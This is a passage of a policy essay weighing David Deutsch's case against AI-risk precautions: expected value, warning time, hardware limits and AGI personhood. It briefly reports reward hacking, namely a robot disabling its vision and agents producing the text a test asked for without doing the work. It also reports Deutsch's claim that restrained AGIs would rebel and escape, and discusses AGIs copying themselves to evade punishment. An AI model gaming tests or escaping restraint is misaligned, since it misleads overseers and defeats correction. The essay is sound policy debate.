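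In the summer of 2026, Kaplan, Newport and Cotra drew very different conclusions from the same attack on Hugging Face, which gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. But his argument is about when people agree that they may act, and it doesn't show that they have anything useful to do. His advice to anyone who can't think of anything is to spend two hours seriously trying.

He also lists papers that had already proposed safety research. One, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so has a reason to switch off its own vision. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents found ways to produce the text a test asked for without doing the exercises. Deutsch could fairly reply that the 2016 paper was about fixed objectives, and therefore about AI and not AGI, but it still described this type of problem before anybody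 had built such agents.

Another commenter accepted something like step 2 but rejected step 4. She thought strong AI would need new theoretical breakthroughs and was probably further off than Yudkowsky believed, but that researchers were already doing relevant safety work.

### What preparation is worth

A precaution can be justified even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a tenth of a 1,000-unit loss, so it saves 100 units if the danger is real and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is 5 units at a 5 per cent chance of danger, well above the cost, but only 0.1 units at a 0.1 per cent chance. The measure breaks even at 1 per cent.

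The starship comparison gives a reason to doubt that a measure would remove a tenth of the loss, but not to doubt the 1 per cent figure. If nobody knows how the technology will work, a measure may remove far less than a tenth.

| Share of the loss removed | Saving if the danger is real | Chance of danger at which a cost of 1 breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 1% |
| One hundredth | 10 | 10% |
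| One thousandth | 1 | 100% |

Someone can think AGI is very likely to be dangerous and still reject a particular measure because it wouldn't help. The measure's cost matters just as much. If the potential loss were 1,000, a long pause that cost 50 and removed a tenth of that loss would break even only if the loss had a 50 per cent chance of occurring.

Deutsch rejects this way of reasoning. He told Pinker that people who give a probability of AI doom are describing the contents of their own minds. He thinks no one can know the real probability of an event that depends on vast numbers of unknown forces. He also considers being asked for a probability a trap. People who answer zero or one break the rules of Bayesian reasoning, because no evidence could change their minds. People who answer one in a million will hear that this is much too high for the end of civilisation, that the loss would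 be infinite, and that they must now do whatever the questioner wants, regardless of the consequences.

He is right about infinite losses. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so the calculation would justify pausing development, because it might destroy us, and also speeding it up, because a pause might let an enemy get there first. Using a finite loss avoids this contradiction. In the example, a one-in-a-million chance would make the measure worth only a ten-thousandth of its price. People can argue about how large the loss would be, but the case for precaution doesn't depend on it being infinite.

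The 1 per cent figure is harder to justify. Pinker defended putting numbers on beliefs because forecasters who do so tend to outperform pundits, but he granted that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" it may amount to picking numbers at random. Forecasters can check their skill on questions such as elections, which are settled soon enough to learn from, but nobody has a record of predicting AGIs.

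A probability estimate can be useful even if it describes only what someone believes. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed the chain reaction with the word "Nuts!" He explained that it was a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi had not measured anything, but his estimate showed that the two men disagreed about which risks they could ignore.

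### Warning time and preparation time

The case for preparing can also be made without probabilities. Waiting for the breakthrough is safe only if the time between recognising it and facing dangerous machines is longer than the time needed to prepare. Suppose people will have three years of warning and adequate preparation takes eight. If they wait for the breakthrough, they will be five years late.

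Those figures are invented, but atomic weapons are a real case. The first atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima six and a half years after the announcement of fission. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 29 years after the announcement.

Deutsch's best reply is that preparation can't begin early because nobody knows what to prepare for, which is true of some of the work. Suppose three of the eight years are spent on work that depends on how the machines are built, and five on general work such as securing computers, training inspectors and passing laws. If people do the general work beforehand, the remaining three years of work fit within the three-year warning.

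This reasoning needs some limit, or it would require people to prepare for every imaginable danger. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion, because nobody knows that aliens exist. A critical rationalist can set the limit by asking for an explanation of how the danger would arise and seeing how well that explanation survives criticism. Deutsch thinks AGI is possible, expects somebody to build it one day, and explains how mistreating AGIs could lead them to revolt. Companies are already trying to build AGI. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how an alien invasion would come about.

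### An AGI on a home computer

How much warning there would be before an AGI arrives depends partly on the hardware it would need. Deutsch told Naval that if he knew how, he could probably write an AGI on the computer he already owns. This makes him wary of proposals to regulate AGI, which he fears would stop him from using his own computer for what he wants to work on.

If his guess is right, limits on computing power are a poor defence against AGI. A rule about training runs above a certain size would apply to companies with giant data centres but miss a person with the right idea and an ordinary computer. To catch that person, a government would have to monitor what people do on their computers, which would be extremely intrusive and probably wouldn't work.

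But the same guess implies that a breakthrough could spread with very little warning, because nobody would have to build a new data centre that outsiders could see. Deutsch says there are billions of computers, and many of them could run the program as soon as somebody published it. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 10-gigabyte file takes about 13 minutes to download. Three years of warning would then be a generous assumption. If an AGI needed a huge data centre instead, outsiders would have more warning, and limits on computing power would have more effect. Deutsch's guess is therefore a good objection to relying on those limits, but it also supports precautions that have to be in place before a breakthrough.

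### Which measures depend on step 2

Security, testing and incident reporting for present systems do not depend on step 2. Companies can isolate their agents properly, test their behavior before release and report incidents to one another whether or not any system will ever create an explanation. The incidents of 2026 are reason enough to take these measures, and Deutsch could accept them as ordinary engineering. Some would also help with an AGI, because a laboratory that can stop thieves from copying its models could protect an AGI the same way.

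The case for limiting large training runs depends more on whether the argument is right, because supporters of these limits expect larger runs to produce more dangerous systems. If steps 2 and 3 are both true, a limit holds back useful tools without preventing any agentic risk. If step 2 is true but step 3 is false, a limit might still prevent harm, because a larger run could produce an agent that is more competent but still not creative. So even someone who is sure that large models will never be creative can't reject these limits on that ground alone.

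The starship comparison is strongest against research on hypothetical minds. Much of this research concerns alignment, the attempt to make an AI's goals match those of its makers. Deutsch told Ferriss that alignment researchers wrongly imagine a mind as a hierarchy with one fixed motivation at the top. He thinks any idea in a mind can conflict with any other. For example, Immanuel Kant believed that our idea of the geometry of space was built into our minds, yet it turned out to conflict with a theory of gravity. If Deutsch is right, a method for fixing an AGI's highest goal will never work. But his claim is also a theory about hypothetical minds, and only research on them can show whether it is true. A few hundred researchers also cost very little compared with a pause, so their work can be worth funding even if most of it fails.

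Adherents fear that precaution would do harm beyond its financial cost. Deutsch told Naval that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, so whatever slows the growth of knowledge makes those evils last longer. If AI could bring forward by one year a treatment that saves a million lives annually, a pause that delayed it by a year would lead to a million deaths that the treatment could have prevented. Deutsch also believes civilisation is in serious danger from its enemies, who could not be relied on to observe a pause. He thinks a society that succeeded in teaching everyone obedience and existing theories would stop improving, which would eventually be disastrous. A government that inspected home computers for forbidden programs would be moving toward such a society. These are serious objections to long pauses and to controls on what people may program, but they have little force against requiring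 a company to report a break-in.

### Persons whom nobody may restrain

Deutsch also claims that true AGIs would be persons. If that rules out restraining them, precaution is never appropriate on his view, because nobody knows enough to prepare before the breakthrough and any restraint afterwards would amount to slavery. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that an AGI built so that it could not help playing chess would be morally entitled to rebel. He told Ferriss that trying to build a mind that can make only so many mistakes is like putting people in a cage: "They will rebel. They will find a way out."

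Deutsch also doubts that anyone can cripple a mind selectively. His example is a novel by Greg Egan, apparently *Quarantine* (1992), whose hero accepts a brain implant that makes disloyalty to his employer unthinkable. People with the implant stay loyal but work out for themselves what they are loyal to. Deutsch prefers persuasion. He thinks people can stop a child from becoming a new Hitler by explaining why Hitler's ideas were bad, and he sees no reason to treat an AGI differently.

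Being persons would not by itself exempt AGIs from restraint. Free societies quarantine people with dangerous infections, require pilots to hold licences and imprison murderers. Deutsch would let courts fine a criminal AGI, which would reduce its access to hardware. Before any AGI exists, there is nobody to enslave, so rules about who may create one restrict only the would-be creators.

His moral views are a strong reason to have such rules. He told Pinker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity. If he is also right that an AGI could run on a home computer, a careless hobbyist might create a person and delete it the same day. Laws against that would have to exist before the breakthrough.

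After the breakthrough, Deutsch would rely on upbringing and rights to keep AGIs from becoming dangerous, as he thinks they do for nearly all children. But AGIs might differ from children in ways that make experience with children a poor guide.

One difference is that an AGI could copy itself. Deutsch answers that two copies on one computer would each get half the memory and half the processing time, and that to avoid this the AGI would have to buy another machine. He compares an AGI that keeps a backup to escape punishment with a gangster boss who lets his minions take the blame, a problem the law can already handle. He also thinks that, with a bit of goodwill, people could settle whether a billion copies should have a billion votes or share one.

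The point about cost is hard to reconcile with his guess about home computers. If a suitable computer costs $1,000, the hardware for a million copies of an AGI costs $1 billion, which a large company or a government could afford. Bringing up a million children costs far more, takes about two decades and produces a million different people. Even if dangerous AGIs were as rare as dangerous children, somebody could make a million copies of one, all with the same aims.

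Another difference is that an AGI could think faster by moving to a better computer, while a person would need a far better link between brain and machine than any that exists. A mind that ran 100 times faster than ours would experience a six-month trial as fifty years. Deutsch considers it a fallacy to worry that AGIs will run on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought, as writing and tallying did. That may be true in the long run, but nobody knows whether the first AGIs would be faster or slower than people, so Deutsch can't rely on their being slow.

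An AGI's motives might also be unfamiliar. Deutsch told Naval and Hall that babies have inborn behaviours, such as smiling, that affect how adults treat them. Most children also come to want affection and approval, which helps when adults explain why cruelty is wrong. An AGI might start with none of this, so it might understand the explanation and still not care about the victims.

Deutsch would answer that a mind creates most of its own content, and that better explanations replace moral errors as they do scientific ones. But he also told Ferriss that there is no upper limit to the number of mistakes a person can make. On his view, that applies to an AGI and to the people who raise the first one, who will have no earlier case to learn from.
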